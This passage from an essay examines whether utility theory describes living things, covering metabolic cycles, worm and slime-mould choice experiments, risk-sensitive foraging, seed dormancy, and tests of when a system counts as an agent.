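Other cycles may sharpen a cell's control over its reactions. If one reaction makes 100 units a minute and the opposite one removes 90, the net output is 10. Speeding up the first by 10 per cent doubles the output to 20. Without the cycle, the same change would raise an output of 10 to only 11. A cycle that makes and breaks down the sugar trehalose helps yeast in a slightly different way. When glucose suddenly arrives, some yeast cells get stuck in a state in which they can't grow. Johan van Heerden and colleagues reported in 2014 that burning some ATP in this cycle makes this less likely.

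Some bacteria burn large amounts of energy when they have plenty of sugar but not enough nitrogen. *Streptococcus bovis*, which lives in the guts of cattle, does so by pumping protons out through its membrane while others leak back in. This need not violate the prediction. Suppose a shortage of nitrogen limits the cell in the small network to 5 building blocks an hour. It then needs only 7.5 of its 12 units of food, so extra energy adds nothing to growth and has a shadow price of zero. The condition that ATP must be worth more than ADP no longer applies.

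*E. coli* is a harder case. Chen Yang and colleagues reported in 2003 that cells growing on glucose turn phosphoenolpyruvate into oxaloacetate and turn some of it back, which consumes ATP. The cycle took as much as 8.2 per cent of the cell's energy. It may prepare the cell to switch from glucose to foods such as acetate, but this proposed benefit has not been measured. Counting the cycle as a success for the fallback prediction would require showing that cells without it switch more slowly, and that the delay harms them more than running the cycle would.

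Biologists have found benefits from the cycles in brown fat and yeast, but the cycle in bumblebees probably produces too little heat to be useful, and the cycle in *E. coli* has no established use. These examples are not a fair sample, because researchers are more likely to study and report cycles that have a use.

### Respiration as a Giffen good

So far, the only idea taken from economics has been shadow prices. In *Microeconomics of Metabolism*, the physicists Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2021) used more of economics to derive less obvious predictions. They treated a cell as a shopper whose income is its nutrient intake, whose goods are its metabolic pathways, and whose utility is its growth rate. The price of a pathway is the amount of nutrient it needs to produce a given output.

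Yamagishi and Hatakeyama applied this to the Warburg effect. Many cancer cells ferment much of their glucose even when they have enough oxygen to respire, although respiration yields far more ATP from the same amount of glucose. Fast-growing bacteria and yeast do something similar. According to the table for the small network, an inefficient route like fermentation should be off. Their explanation is that respiration uses more of some other limited resource, such as protein or space in the cell.

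Imagine a cell with 300 units of space. A unit of respiration uses 1 unit of sugar and 20 of space and yields 10 units of energy. A unit of fermentation uses 1 unit of sugar and 3 of space and yields 2 units of energy. Each unit of growth takes one unit of energy and one of space. The fastest growth is then:

| Sugar available | Sugar per unit of respiration | Respiration | Fermentation | Growth |
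|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 112 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 116 |
| 40 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 110 |

In the second row the cell has more sugar but respires less, because the extra sugar lets it save space. In the third row a drug has made respiration half as efficient, and the cell respires more. Economists call a good that people buy more of when its price rises a Giffen good. The textbook example is bread in a poor household. If bread becomes more expensive, the family can no longer afford meat and has to eat more bread.

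Fermentation isn't wasteful here once space has a value. In the first row, the shadow prices are 0.4 for sugar, 0.32 for space and 0.68 for energy. Fermentation uses sugar and space worth 0.4 + 3 × 0.32 = 1.36 and makes energy worth the same amount, 2 × 0.68 = 1.36. But this supports the theory only if someone measures how much space each pathway uses.

Yamagishi and Hatakeyama support the prediction with experiments on uncouplers, drugs that make respiration less efficient by letting protons leak back across the membrane. Several kinds of cell respire more when given these drugs. The theory also predicts that cells will suddenly stop using respiration if it becomes too inefficient. In this example, that happens when respiration needs more than 5 units of sugar to do what one unit did before. Earlier experiments on yeast had found such a sudden change above a critical dose of uncoupler.

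But the rise in respiration has a simpler explanation. Protons that have built up outside the membrane normally hold respiration back, so it speeds up when they leak away. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that carry out respiration, have no growth to maximise once biologists have removed them from the cell, yet uncouplers still speed up their respiration.

Researchers also did not need consumer theory to predict that respiration falls as glucose becomes abundant. *Catabolic efficiency of aerobic glycolysis* (Vazquez, Liu and colleagues, 2010) had already reported a slight fall in respiration in a flux balance model with limited space. *Genome-Scale Metabolic Modeling Elucidates the Role of Proliferative Adaptation* (Shlomi, Benyamini and colleagues, 2011) derived the Warburg effect by maximising growth in a model of human metabolism.

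The explanation requires fermentation to produce more energy than respiration from the scarce resource, and more recent measurements have put this in doubt. According to *Overflow metabolism originates from growth optimization and cell heterogeneity*, recent studies found that respiration produces more energy per unit of protein in many yeast and cancer cells. *The Warburg Effect is the result of faster ATP production by glycolysis* disputes that fermentation is the slower route when glucose is abundant, but it replaces growth as the goal with ATP production. Its model assumes that cells produce ATP as fast as they can, whether or not they are growing. The model uses five measured quantities and no adjustable ones to predict when *E. coli*, yeast and mammalian cells start to ferment.

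### A test that doesn't need to know the goal

In *Linear Response Theory of Evolved Metabolic Systems*, Yamagishi and Hatakeyama (2022) derived a prediction that avoids choosing between these goals. It is a version of Slutsky's condition for shoppers:

∂v/∂q = −v · ∂v/∂I

where v is the flux of a reaction or pathway, q is its price and I is the supply of a nutrient. Slutsky's equation normally has another term, for how readily a shopper replaces one good with another. That term disappears here because a cell can't make up for a shortage of one ingredient by using more of a different one.

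In the first row of the last table, respiration is 4, and each extra unit of sugar lowers it by 0.2. The formula therefore predicts that respiration rises at a rate of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 per unit of price, at least for small changes. Solving the example directly gives the same rate. A biologist could measure how a flux responds to extra food and then predict how it responds to a drug, without knowing what the cell is maximising.

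The formula could easily fail. Imagine a cell that always sends a tenth of its sugar to respiration. With 40 units of sugar it also respires 4, and each extra unit of sugar raises this by 0.1. The formula predicts that a price rise will lower respiration at a rate of 0.4, but the real rate would be 4, ten times the prediction. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama checked the formula on computer models of *E. coli* with up to 931 reactions, and it held for several optimisation goals. But those models optimise by construction, so the result confirms the derivation but doesn't show that it applies to real bacteria. The formula also covers only gradual changes, not sudden switches. For gradual changes, Yamagishi and Hatakeyama accept that a deviation in a real cell would mean its regulation isn't optimal.

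Models of this kind also predict that each extra unit of a nutrient adds no more to growth than the last. In the example with 300 units of space, the first 10 units of sugar add 10 units of growth each, and the next 50 add 0.4 each. *Global Constraint Principle for Microbial Growth Law* (2024) derives this pattern of diminishing returns from limits on the cell's resources and proposes testing it by experiment. It attributes any departure from the pattern to factors beyond optimised metabolism that also limit growth. Unless someone can name and measure such a factor, that explanation would make the theory compatible with almost any result.

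### Utility or selection for growth?

Most of the successful predictions in this field assume that microbes maximise growth or something close to it. Biologists got that assumption from natural selection, which favours bacteria that leave more descendants, and not from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Growth is a utility function in the mathematical sense, so bacteria that maximise it are coherent. But someone who believed in selection and had never heard of utility theory would expect the same results, so the results can't favour one view over the other.

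Selection also explains the failures better. Berkhout, Bruggeman and Teusink (2012), in *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks*, treat each proposed goal as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and point out that selection improves fitness but doesn't necessarily make it optimal. This fits Ibarra's bacteria, which grew poorly on glycerol until selection improved their growth. Researchers choose other goals for cells that don't grow much. Töpfer and colleagues mention low total flux for blood cells and low use of light for plants. If researchers assign each kind of cell whichever goal fits it best, a good fit is weak evidence that the cell has a goal.

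Researchers could distinguish the two views by testing Yamagishi and Hatakeyama's formula on *E. coli* growing on glycerol, before and after 700 generations of selection. If the formula failed before selection and held afterwards, that would suggest selection for growth had made the cells coherent. If it already held in the slow-growing ancestors, they would be using their resources consistently for some goal other than fast growth on glycerol. Utility theory allows for that, but researchers would not have predicted it from selection for growth on glycerol.

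## Choices made by worms, insects, slime moulds and plants

Biologists have to assume a goal for a bacterium before they can judge how well its metabolism serves that goal. With animals, they can offer alternatives, record the choices and check whether any utility function fits, as economists do with shoppers. They have also found ways to do this with slime moulds and plants.

### A food budget for a worm

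Katzen and colleagues held each nematode by the middle in a narrow chamber, at the border between two streams of liquid, where it could still swing its head from one stream to the other. One stream carried *Comamonas* and the other *Bacillus simplex*, on which worms grow more slowly. Worms swallow bacteria by contracting their throats, and electrodes in the chamber detected each contraction, or pump.

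The experiment treated pumps as money. Each pump draws in roughly the same volume, so halving a stream's density doubles the price of its food, because a worm needs twice as many pumps for the same meal. The worms pumped at such different rates that the experimenters couldn't give them all the same budget, so they used the fraction of its pumps that each worm made in each stream. Suppose the better food has a density of 1 and the other a density of 3. A worm that makes 60 per cent of its pumps in the better food eats 0.6 units of it and 1.2 units of the other. It could have had 1 unit of the better food alone, 3 units of the other alone, or any mixture in between.

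The experiment used 203 worms and seven combinations of densities. About half the worms had lived with both foods beforehand. To keep the worms from filling up, the experimenters tested each one for only 12 minutes and on only one combination, so each group had 6 to 28 worms. They then applied GARP, the consistency test for purchases, to the group averages and found no violations. The worms generally preferred the better food, but when it was dilute enough, they used most of their pumps on the other food.

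### Who else would pass?

Katzen and colleagues calculated that a random chooser would pass the test on their seven budgets 87 per cent of the time, so the test had a power of only 13 per cent. They also considered a set of 11 budgets from experiments on people, which a random chooser passes only 6 per cent of the time. No worm faced those 11 budgets. Instead, the experimenters fitted a curve to the seven observed averages and used it to predict what worms would choose on the 11, and the predicted choices passed.

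Averaging weakens the test further. The 87 per cent figure comes from treating each group's result as a single random draw. If every worm had chosen at random, the average of 15 or so worms would have been close to one half on every budget, and such averages almost never contradict one another. The result also doesn't show that any individual worm is consistent, because no worm chose twice.

Katzen and colleagues proved a result that explains why the predicted choices passed. With two foods, a chooser can violate GARP only by eating less of one food when it becomes more abundant and the other becomes scarcer. A worm that gives the food that has become more abundant at least as large a share of its pumps as before will eat more of it. So any worm whose share for a food never falls as that food becomes relatively more abundant must pass, whatever the budgets.

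A worm that ignored the food altogether, swinging its head evenly and spending half its pumps in each stream, would pass GARP perfectly. Its choices would also fit a utility function, the amount of one food multiplied by the amount of the other. The real worms did respond to the food's density and quality, but only a worm that turned sharply towards a food as it became scarcer could have failed GARP, and hardly anyone would have expected worms to do that.

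The law of demand is easy to satisfy here for a similar reason. In a separate experiment with one food at a time, worms ate less as the price rose. But the experimenters calculated consumption as pumps multiplied by food density, and price as one divided by food density, so a worm that pumped at a constant rate would eat half as much when the price doubled. The real worms ate about a quarter as much because they also pump more slowly when food is less dense.

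The worms' choices also fitted a utility function that economists often use for shoppers:

U = (β · H^ρ + (1 − β) · M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

H and M are the amounts of high-quality and medium-quality food the worm eats, β is the weight on the high-quality food, and ρ measures how readily the worm replaces one food with the other. With β = 2/3 and ρ = 1/2, for example, a worm should spend 80 per cent of its pumps on the high-quality food when the two foods are equally dense, 50 per cent when the medium-quality food is four times as dense, and 20 per cent when it is sixteen times as dense. Training raised both β and ρ.

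Katzen and colleagues take the good fit as evidence that a model of human consumers also applies to an animal whose ancestors split from ours 600 million years ago. But for foods that partly replace each other, this function implies an S-shaped curve for the share of pumps, with the same formula as the curve they had already fitted to the shares. Any animal that gradually moves from one food to the other as the foods' relative density changes would probably fit this curve fairly well.

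### How a worm steers

The worms pumped at almost the same rate in both foods. They ate more of one food by bending their heads further to that side, which kept their heads in it longer. Katzen and colleagues suggest that sensory neurons control this bending. Some become active when an attractive smell fades, and activating two of them cuts a head bend short. Others become active when the smell gets stronger, and may extend the bend. If the combined effect grows steadily with the difference between the streams, the worm's share of pumps will rise steadily too, and the worm will pass GARP.

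For this mechanism to work, the worm only has to compare what it smells now with what it smelled a moment ago. Nothing in it has to represent how much a meal is worth. Similarly, a heater with a thermostat runs longer in a colder room without storing a ranking of temperatures and fuel bills.

Katzen and colleagues looked for a representation of value in AWC, a pair of neurons that responds to food. They compared its activity at all seven density ratios with the utility of the worms' choices, their preferences, and more than fifteen other economic quantities, and found no match. AWC responded most strongly when the two foods were about equally dense, which is when density doesn't help the worm find the better one. The worm has 11 other pairs of food-sensing neurons, so value could still be represented elsewhere, but the worms' passing the test gives no reason to think so. One reviewer of the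 paper suspected that simple chemical sensing could explain everything, and another complained that Katzen and colleagues had not said what the worms were maximising.

They had at least ruled out some candidates for what a worm maximises. A worm maximising its intake of the better food would never have eaten the other, and one maximising its total intake would have stayed in the denser stream. In a simple model, a worm maximising growth would also have stayed there, because worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the other, a difference too small to make up for the differences in density. The real worms ate both foods. They may benefit from variety, they may be checking whether something better has turned up on the other side, or they may be unable to stop their heads from swinging.

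### Smells that change the ranking

Consistency is harder with three options, because preferences can then form a circle like the one that cost Ann her dollar. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the centre of a dish with a different attractive smell or taste on each side. They compared 28 options, including a blank, in all 378 possible pairs. In more than 85 per cent of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option had attracted more of them when tested against the blank.

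But one circle appeared reliably. At certain concentrations, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce such a circle even if each member is consistent, just as three voters with different rankings can produce a circular majority. To check for this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so they weren't a minority with a different stable ranking.

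The worms' preferences were circular in only 3 per cent of the 243 combinations of three chemicals for which the researchers had enough data. If every pairwise preference were a coin toss, a quarter would be circular, so the worms were far more consistent than chance. However, the percentage depends heavily on which chemicals the researchers included.

Iwanir and colleagues traced the worms' circular preferences to their senses. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. So the smells don't have fixed values for the worm, because one changes its response to the other.

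In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization in chemosensory pathways*, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019) tested a related condition, that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom about mixing gambles. In most cases a third smell made no difference, but worms that preferred benzaldehyde to pyrazine reversed their preference when the dish also contained enough 2-butanone.

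Both AWC neurons detect benzaldehyde, but only one detects 2-butanone, and neither is needed to detect pyrazine. Cohen and colleagues found that worms reversed their preference when the third smell acted on a neuron that senses the first option but not the second. They reasoned that worms with two copies of that neuron should reverse more readily, and such mutants did so at lower concentrations.

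A group's choices can reverse without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose 60 commuters take the red bus and 40 drive. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, 30 passengers may switch to it, leaving 30 on the red bus and 40 in cars. Cars now outnumber red bus passengers, though nobody has changed their mind about buses and cars. In the same way, 2-butanone might have attracted worms that would otherwise have gone to benzaldehyde. But Cohen and colleagues also mixed 2-butanone into the jelly throughout the dish, so that no worm could go to it instead, and preferences still shifted.

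A defender of utility theory can reply that worms want food, not smells, and that 2-butanone stops them from detecting benzaldehyde properly. Similarly, a shopper who can't read a label may choose badly without having inconsistent preferences. The reply is reasonable, and biologists can check the assumption it rejects, that the worms detect the smells properly. But they worked out which combinations would fail from the wiring of the neurons, not from utility theory.

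### Bees, hummingbirds and a slime mould

Insects with larger brains can also have circular preferences. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported them in some honeybees choosing between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much nectar they held. A bee could behave this way by choosing the flower with more nectar unless that flower is much deeper. Suppose three flowers are 4, 6 and 8 millimetres deep and hold 1, 2 and 3 microlitres of nectar. If the bee ignores a 2-millimetre difference in depth but not a 4-millimetre one, it prefers the second flower to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

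Experiments on hummingbirds tested how adding an inferior option, or decoy, affects their choices. One flower offered 15 microlitres of nectar with 40 per cent sugar, and another offered 45 microlitres with 30 per cent. When the experimenters added a flower with 10 microlitres at 35 per cent, worse than the first in both volume and sugar, the birds' preference for the second flower over the first became stronger. People usually shift the other way, towards the option that is better than the decoy in both respects.

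*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* suggests that the decoy may have changed the birds' preferences by leaving them with less energy. The three flowers yielded energy at net rates of 81.9, 92.0 and 59.5 joules per second, and the birds made about a fifth of their visits to the decoy. If they divided the remaining visits equally, the decoy would have lowered their average from about 87 to about 81 joules per second. In the paper's experiments on starlings, a decoy affected choices when the birds' energy reserves differed between conditions, but not when the reserves were the same.

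Hunger may not account for every case. Bateson (2002) gave starlings a choice between one option that provided a fixed number of food pellets and two that provided variable numbers. Their preferences were transitive, and adding an option never made a bird more likely to choose one of the others. But adding the third option strengthened their preference for their favourite over their second choice. As in the bus example, this shift can occur without any change in underlying preferences. An increase in an existing option's share of choices would be harder to explain, because adding a bus can't increase the number of passengers on an old one.

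The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It can cover more than 900 square centimetres as it spreads in search of food. Light damages it, and *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) describes it trading food against this danger by feeding in the light only if the food there was five times as concentrated as the food in the dark.

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, used the slime mould's aversion to light to test whether its choices were consistent. Its preferences between pairs of foods were transitive. But it had no clear favourite between a richer food in the light and a poorer one in the dark until the experimenters added a third food, also in the dark, that was poorer still. It then chose the better of the two dark foods over the lit one by about 80 per cent to 20, according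 to National Geographic's *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational* describes this effect in slime moulds that the experimenters had starved.

Latty and Beekman concluded that organisms don't need neurons to compare options with one another instead of giving each a fixed value, and that such comparison may be general among living things. Their conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Hemingway (2021) lists decoy effects in frogs and fish as well as slime moulds, but adds that the conditions that produce them are still poorly understood. Decoys affect individual ants, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that whole *Temnothorax* colonies are immune in some situations when choosing a nest.

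Results from outside the laboratory are also mixed. *To eat, or not to eat* reports that wild swamp wallabies investigated the available foods more when shown a food they could not reach, but the unreachable food changed what they ate in only one of two trials, and only weakly. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, report that an unavailable food did affect the choices of free-ranging animals.

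### Can circular preferences be good for survival?

An animal may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because choosing this way helps it survive. Houston, McNamara and Steer showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) that the best choice can depend on options the animal doesn't take now, because one of them may protect it against bad luck later.

Here is a small example. A bird needs three seeds to survive the night and has time for two more visits to feeding patches. Patch A always gives at least one seed, and one time in ten it gives two. Patch B gives two seeds with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise none. Patch C gives three with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise none. On any given day only two of the patches are open, and both stay open for both visits. If the bird makes the best possible second visit, its chances of surviving are:

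| Open patches | Visit this one first | Chance of surviving | Visit the other first | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.64 | B | 0.60 |
| B and C | B | 0.44 | C | 0.36 |
| A and C | C | 0.36 | A | 0.28 |

A bird that maximises its chance of surviving therefore goes to A before B, B before C, and C before A. Patch A is a good start when B is open, because B will probably supply the two seeds the bird still needs, but a poor one when only C can supply them. The bird's preferences are circular if we treat the patches as the outcomes. But if we treat survival as the outcome, the bird maximises expected utility, and nobody can exploit it through its circular choices.

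*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about an animal that maximises its rate of feeding. In that paper, the foods the animal can see now are a clue to what will be available soon. BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational* explains that an animal deciding whether to eat a poor food must consider whether a better one might appear while it eats. For certain food values and probabilities, the best policy is circular, and for others the best choice between two foods depends on a third.

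These models show that natural selection could produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in bees or slime moulds. To explain a particular violation, a biologist would have to measure how often each food appears and disappears in the organism's habitat, then calculate which choices should be circular. The result could easily differ from the observed choices, since most combinations of values and probabilities might give an ordinary ranking or a circle in the opposite direction.

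Cohen and colleagues tested and rejected the explanation that benzaldehyde and 2-butanone together might signal something harmful in the wild, which would make it sensible to avoid benzaldehyde when both were present. Worms found a mixture of the two more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, and about as attractive as expected from adding together the attraction of each smell. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the reversal was "a 'bug', not a 'feature'". The reversals could still have some other advantage, but an explanation based on it would also have to account for why they depend on which neuron detects which smell.

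A more general experiment could raise animals in two environments. In one, an inferior food would reliably appear shortly before a shortage, and in the other it would predict nothing. If animals use the food as a signal, the first group should learn to respond to it and the second to ignore it. A defender of this explanation might then say that both groups were following a rule that had evolved in the wild. *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* suggests something similar about mice, whose foraging changed in response to food they couldn't reach. That may be right, but it needs evidence about the wild, because otherwise any odd choice could count as adaptive somewhere.

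### The energy-budget rule

In the example of the bird and its patches, utility had a meaning before the bird made any choice. John Maynard Smith, who helped bring game theory into evolutionary biology, thought this was a large advantage. In 1982 he remarked that game theory had, paradoxically, proved easier to apply to biology than to economic behaviour, for which it was designed, partly because it requires a single scale for very different outcomes. Economists use utility, which he called "a somewhat artificial and uncomfortable concept", whereas biologists have Darwinian fitness. A second reason, which he thought more important, was that biologists can replace human rationality with evolutionary stability. A strategy is stable if, once most of a population uses it, no rare alternative does better. There are good theoretical reasons to expect populations to evolve towards such strategies,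 but people are often irrational.

A prediction about risk follows from the first of these reasons. Suppose a small bird survives the night only if it has gathered at least R units of food by dusk. If the amount it gathers follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, then

chance of surviving = Φ((μ − R)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ is greater than R, the fraction is positive and a smaller σ makes it larger, so the bird should avoid risk. If μ is less than R, the fraction is negative and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, so the bird should seek risk. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

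For example, suppose the bird needs 100 seeds. If it expects 110, its chance of surviving is 98 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 and only 69 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. If it expects 90, its chance is 2 per cent with the smaller standard deviation and 31 per cent with the larger one. In that case it should even accept a lower average in exchange for more risk. An average of 80 with a standard deviation of 20 gives it a 16 per cent chance, compared with 2 per cent for an average of 90 with a standard deviation of 5.

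In 1980 Thomas Caraco and two colleagues tested this on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. The juncos chose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. They preferred the fixed number when they were getting enough food to meet their daily needs, and the variable number when they were not. Ten years later, Caraco and other colleagues changed the birds' needs by changing the temperature. The juncos avoided risk at 19°C and sought it at 1°C, when they had to burn more energy to keep warm.

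This is a good test because the experimenters could calculate the birds' energy needs without observing their choices between certain and risky food. It also distinguishes the rule from the simpler idea that each extra seed is worth less than the last, which would make a bird avoid risk in both conditions.

But the rule hasn't held up well across other species. Many animals avoid variable amounts of food whether or not they are getting enough. Most prefer variable delays to fixed ones, again largely regardless of how well fed they are. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson, who reviewed these experiments in the 1990s, suggested that these preferences come from how animals perceive and learn about rewards. For instance, an animal that values a meal at one divided by the wait will value a fixed wait of 10 seconds at 0.1. It will value an equal chance of 2 or 18 seconds at about 0.28 on average,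 even though the average wait is the same. Such an animal will seek variable delays whether it's full or starving.

### Peas and rats

Efrat Dener, Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested the rule on pea plants in 2016. They divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant nutrient level and one whose level varied around the same average. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low and in the constant pot when it was high, as the rule predicts. Pea plants have no neurons, and the evidence from animals was weak at the time.

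Dener and colleagues pointed out that the peas might not be responding to risk as such. If the roots in each pot grow by 1, 2 or 5 units when the nutrient level is 1, 2 or 3, a constant level of 2 produces 2 units of growth, while alternating between 1 and 3 produces 3 units on average. If growth levels off at higher concentrations, the constant pot will have the advantage there. In both cases, the plant would not need to compare the pots. Experimenters could test whether it does by keeping one pot the same and changing only how much the nutrient level in the other varies. If roots respond only to their own pot, growth in the unchanged pot would stay the same.

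*Decision Making in Plants* defends a functional analogy between choices in plants, slime moulds and other organisms. That analogy makes it reasonable to test utility theory on these organisms, but doesn't establish whether the chooser is the whole plant or each root. If each root responds separately, utility theory may describe their combined behaviour even if no single set of preferences produces it.

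Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Don MacDonald gave rats a version of Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio test in 1985. Like many of the people in the original test, the rats shifted towards the larger, less certain reward when both probabilities fell by the same factor, which violates expected utility theory. The rats received real rewards and learned the probabilities by experience, so hypothetical sums and question wording can't explain the violation.

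The energy-budget rule may explain this. A rat that makes many choices a day will get only a quarter as much food if the probabilities fall to a quarter of their original values. It may then be short of food, and seeking risk may be its best chance of getting enough. The rat could then be maximising expected utility over a whole day's food, even though it violates the theory if each reward counts as a separate outcome. Experimenters could test this by giving the rats extra food after each session to keep their daily total the same. If the shift remained, hunger could not be the reason.

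### Seeds that wait

For some desert plants, germinating after rain is a gamble. If the rest of the season is dry, the seedlings die without producing any seeds. Many of these plants are annuals, so a plant whose seeds all germinated in such a year would leave no descendants. Seeds that stay dormant can germinate in a later year. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen worked out what fraction of seeds should germinate.

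Suppose a germinating seed yields 4 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, that the two kinds of year are equally likely, and that every dormant seed survives. If a fraction g germinates, the number of seeds is multiplied by

1 − g + 4g = 1 + 3g in a good year, and by 1 − g in a bad year.

The average of these is 1 + g, which is greatest when every seed germinates. But the population's growth multiplies from year to year, so one year with a factor of zero destroys everything. Over many years, about half of them good, the typical growth per year is the geometric mean:

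√((1 + 3g)(1 − g))

Setting the derivative of the expression under the root to zero gives 2 − 6g = 0, so g = 1/3.

| Fraction germinating | Average factor | Long-run factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

If a third of a plant type's seeds germinate each year, it will have almost 18 times as many seeds after ten good years and ten bad ones as it had at the start. If two thirds germinate each year, it will end with the same number it started with, even though its average yearly growth factor is higher. Biologists call the more cautious strategy bet-hedging.

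Maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the number of seeds. Bernoulli proposed the logarithm as the utility of wealth, and here it follows from the way populations multiply. But it applies to the whole lineage, not to a single seed. A seed that germinates has an even chance of yielding 4 seeds or none, and a dormant seed remains one seed for certain. Under expected utility, a random mixture of two options is never better than both of them, yet here it is better for one third of the seeds to germinate and two thirds to stay dormant than for all of them to do the same thing. This doesn't contradict expected utility, because all the seeds face the same weather and so their fates aren't independent. Fitness gives biologists a scale, as Maynard Smith said, but they still have to decide whose fitness to measure and over how many generations.

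The theory predicts that plants should keep more seeds dormant where seasons are less reliable. In 2007 Lawrence Venable tested this with more than two decades of records on winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert near Tucson, Arizona. As predicted, a smaller fraction of seeds germinated in species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year. Reproductive success was calculated from counts of plants and seeds, so the risk was not inferred from the germination it was supposed to explain.

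Predicting the actual fraction for each species is harder. Jennifer Gremer and Venable tried this in 2014 for 12 species, using the seeds' measured survival and yields. Models that ignored crowding, as the calculation above does, did not match the observed fractions. Because plants compete, each seedling yields less in a good year if many others have germinated, which reduces the benefit of germinating. When Gremer and Venable included this competition and calculated the evolutionarily stable fraction, their predictions closely matched the observed fractions.

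## What would show that a system is an agent?

Gremer and Venable predicted how many seeds would germinate without assuming that seeds have goals. Many people who apply utility theory to living things go further and believe that a bacterium or an animal is an agent, with goals and some model of its surroundings. This belief is useful to science only if it leads to predictions that we couldn't make, or couldn't make as easily, from a description of the system's mechanism.

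Wentworth turned this into a challenge in *Embedded Agency*. He imagined a physical model of *E. coli* that covers every gene, reaction and motor and correctly predicts the result of any experiment. Biologists say the cell takes in information and makes decisions that roughly maximise its fitness in its ancestors' environment. If they are right, Wentworth reasoned, anyone with the model should be able to calculate what the cell wants and what it believes about its surroundings. He asked which equations that person would have to solve.

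Ngo objected that Wentworth used "approximates" so loosely that it was misleading. One of his examples was the blue-minimising robot, an imaginary machine whose program fires a laser at anything blue. It seems to want less blue in the world, but it would keep firing at a blue hologram forever. Wentworth replied that Ngo was treating the system as a black box, and that once we know what it computes, we can check whether it prefers, say, to travel in circles by looking at how it uses its internal notion of travelling in circles. That would work for a program with readable labels, but in a bacterium we would first have to know which molecules serve as internal notions. Identifying them is part of what Wentworth's equations are supposed to do.

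Wentworth posed the same problem for financial markets, whose prices seem to reflect expectations about the future. When he tried to work out a market's utility function, he found that markets generally don't have one, even if they leave no opportunity for risk-free profit. He suggested describing a market as a committee of agents instead.

One sceptic conjectured that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is not qualitatively different from a vapour bubble growing in a pot of boiling water, which we could describe as maximising its volume. But that description would wrongly predict that small bubbles grow. A bubble grows only if its vapour pressure exceeds the pressure of the water plus the pressure from surface tension, which is greater in smaller bubbles. In water at 105°C under normal air pressure, a bubble of pure vapour less than about 12 micrometres across shrinks and disappears. Even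 when the description predicts correctly, it doesn't save any effort, because the rule about pressure is almost as short.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett dealt with such cases by asking how we predict what a thing will do. When we take the physical stance, we work from its composition and the laws of physics. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can take the intentional stance towards a bubble, but we gain little from it. Dennett thought that the patterns we find this way can be real, but he did not require anything inside the system to look like a belief or a desire.

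Treating a system as an agent makes predictions shorter but somewhat less accurate. To predict a chess computer's next move from physics, we would have to track billions of transistors. If we assume that it wants to win, we can predict that it will move its queen out of danger, though perhaps not which of three safe squares it will choose. Suppose that this rule takes 20 bits to state, and that each move then takes one more bit to specify. A complete table of the computer's behaviour takes 1,000 bits and specifies every move exactly. For any record of fewer than 980 moves, the rule and its extra bits are shorter than the table.

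The intentional stance can't be more accurate than Wentworth's complete physical model, but it can apply to many mechanisms at once. Two chess programs with entirely different code will both take an undefended queen, and someone who knew only the first program's code could not have predicted this about the second.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. Its example is an object that moves around a grid of squares with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the object follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated by Bayes's rule using the object's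 observed moves.

The table below gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the path, so lower numbers are better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

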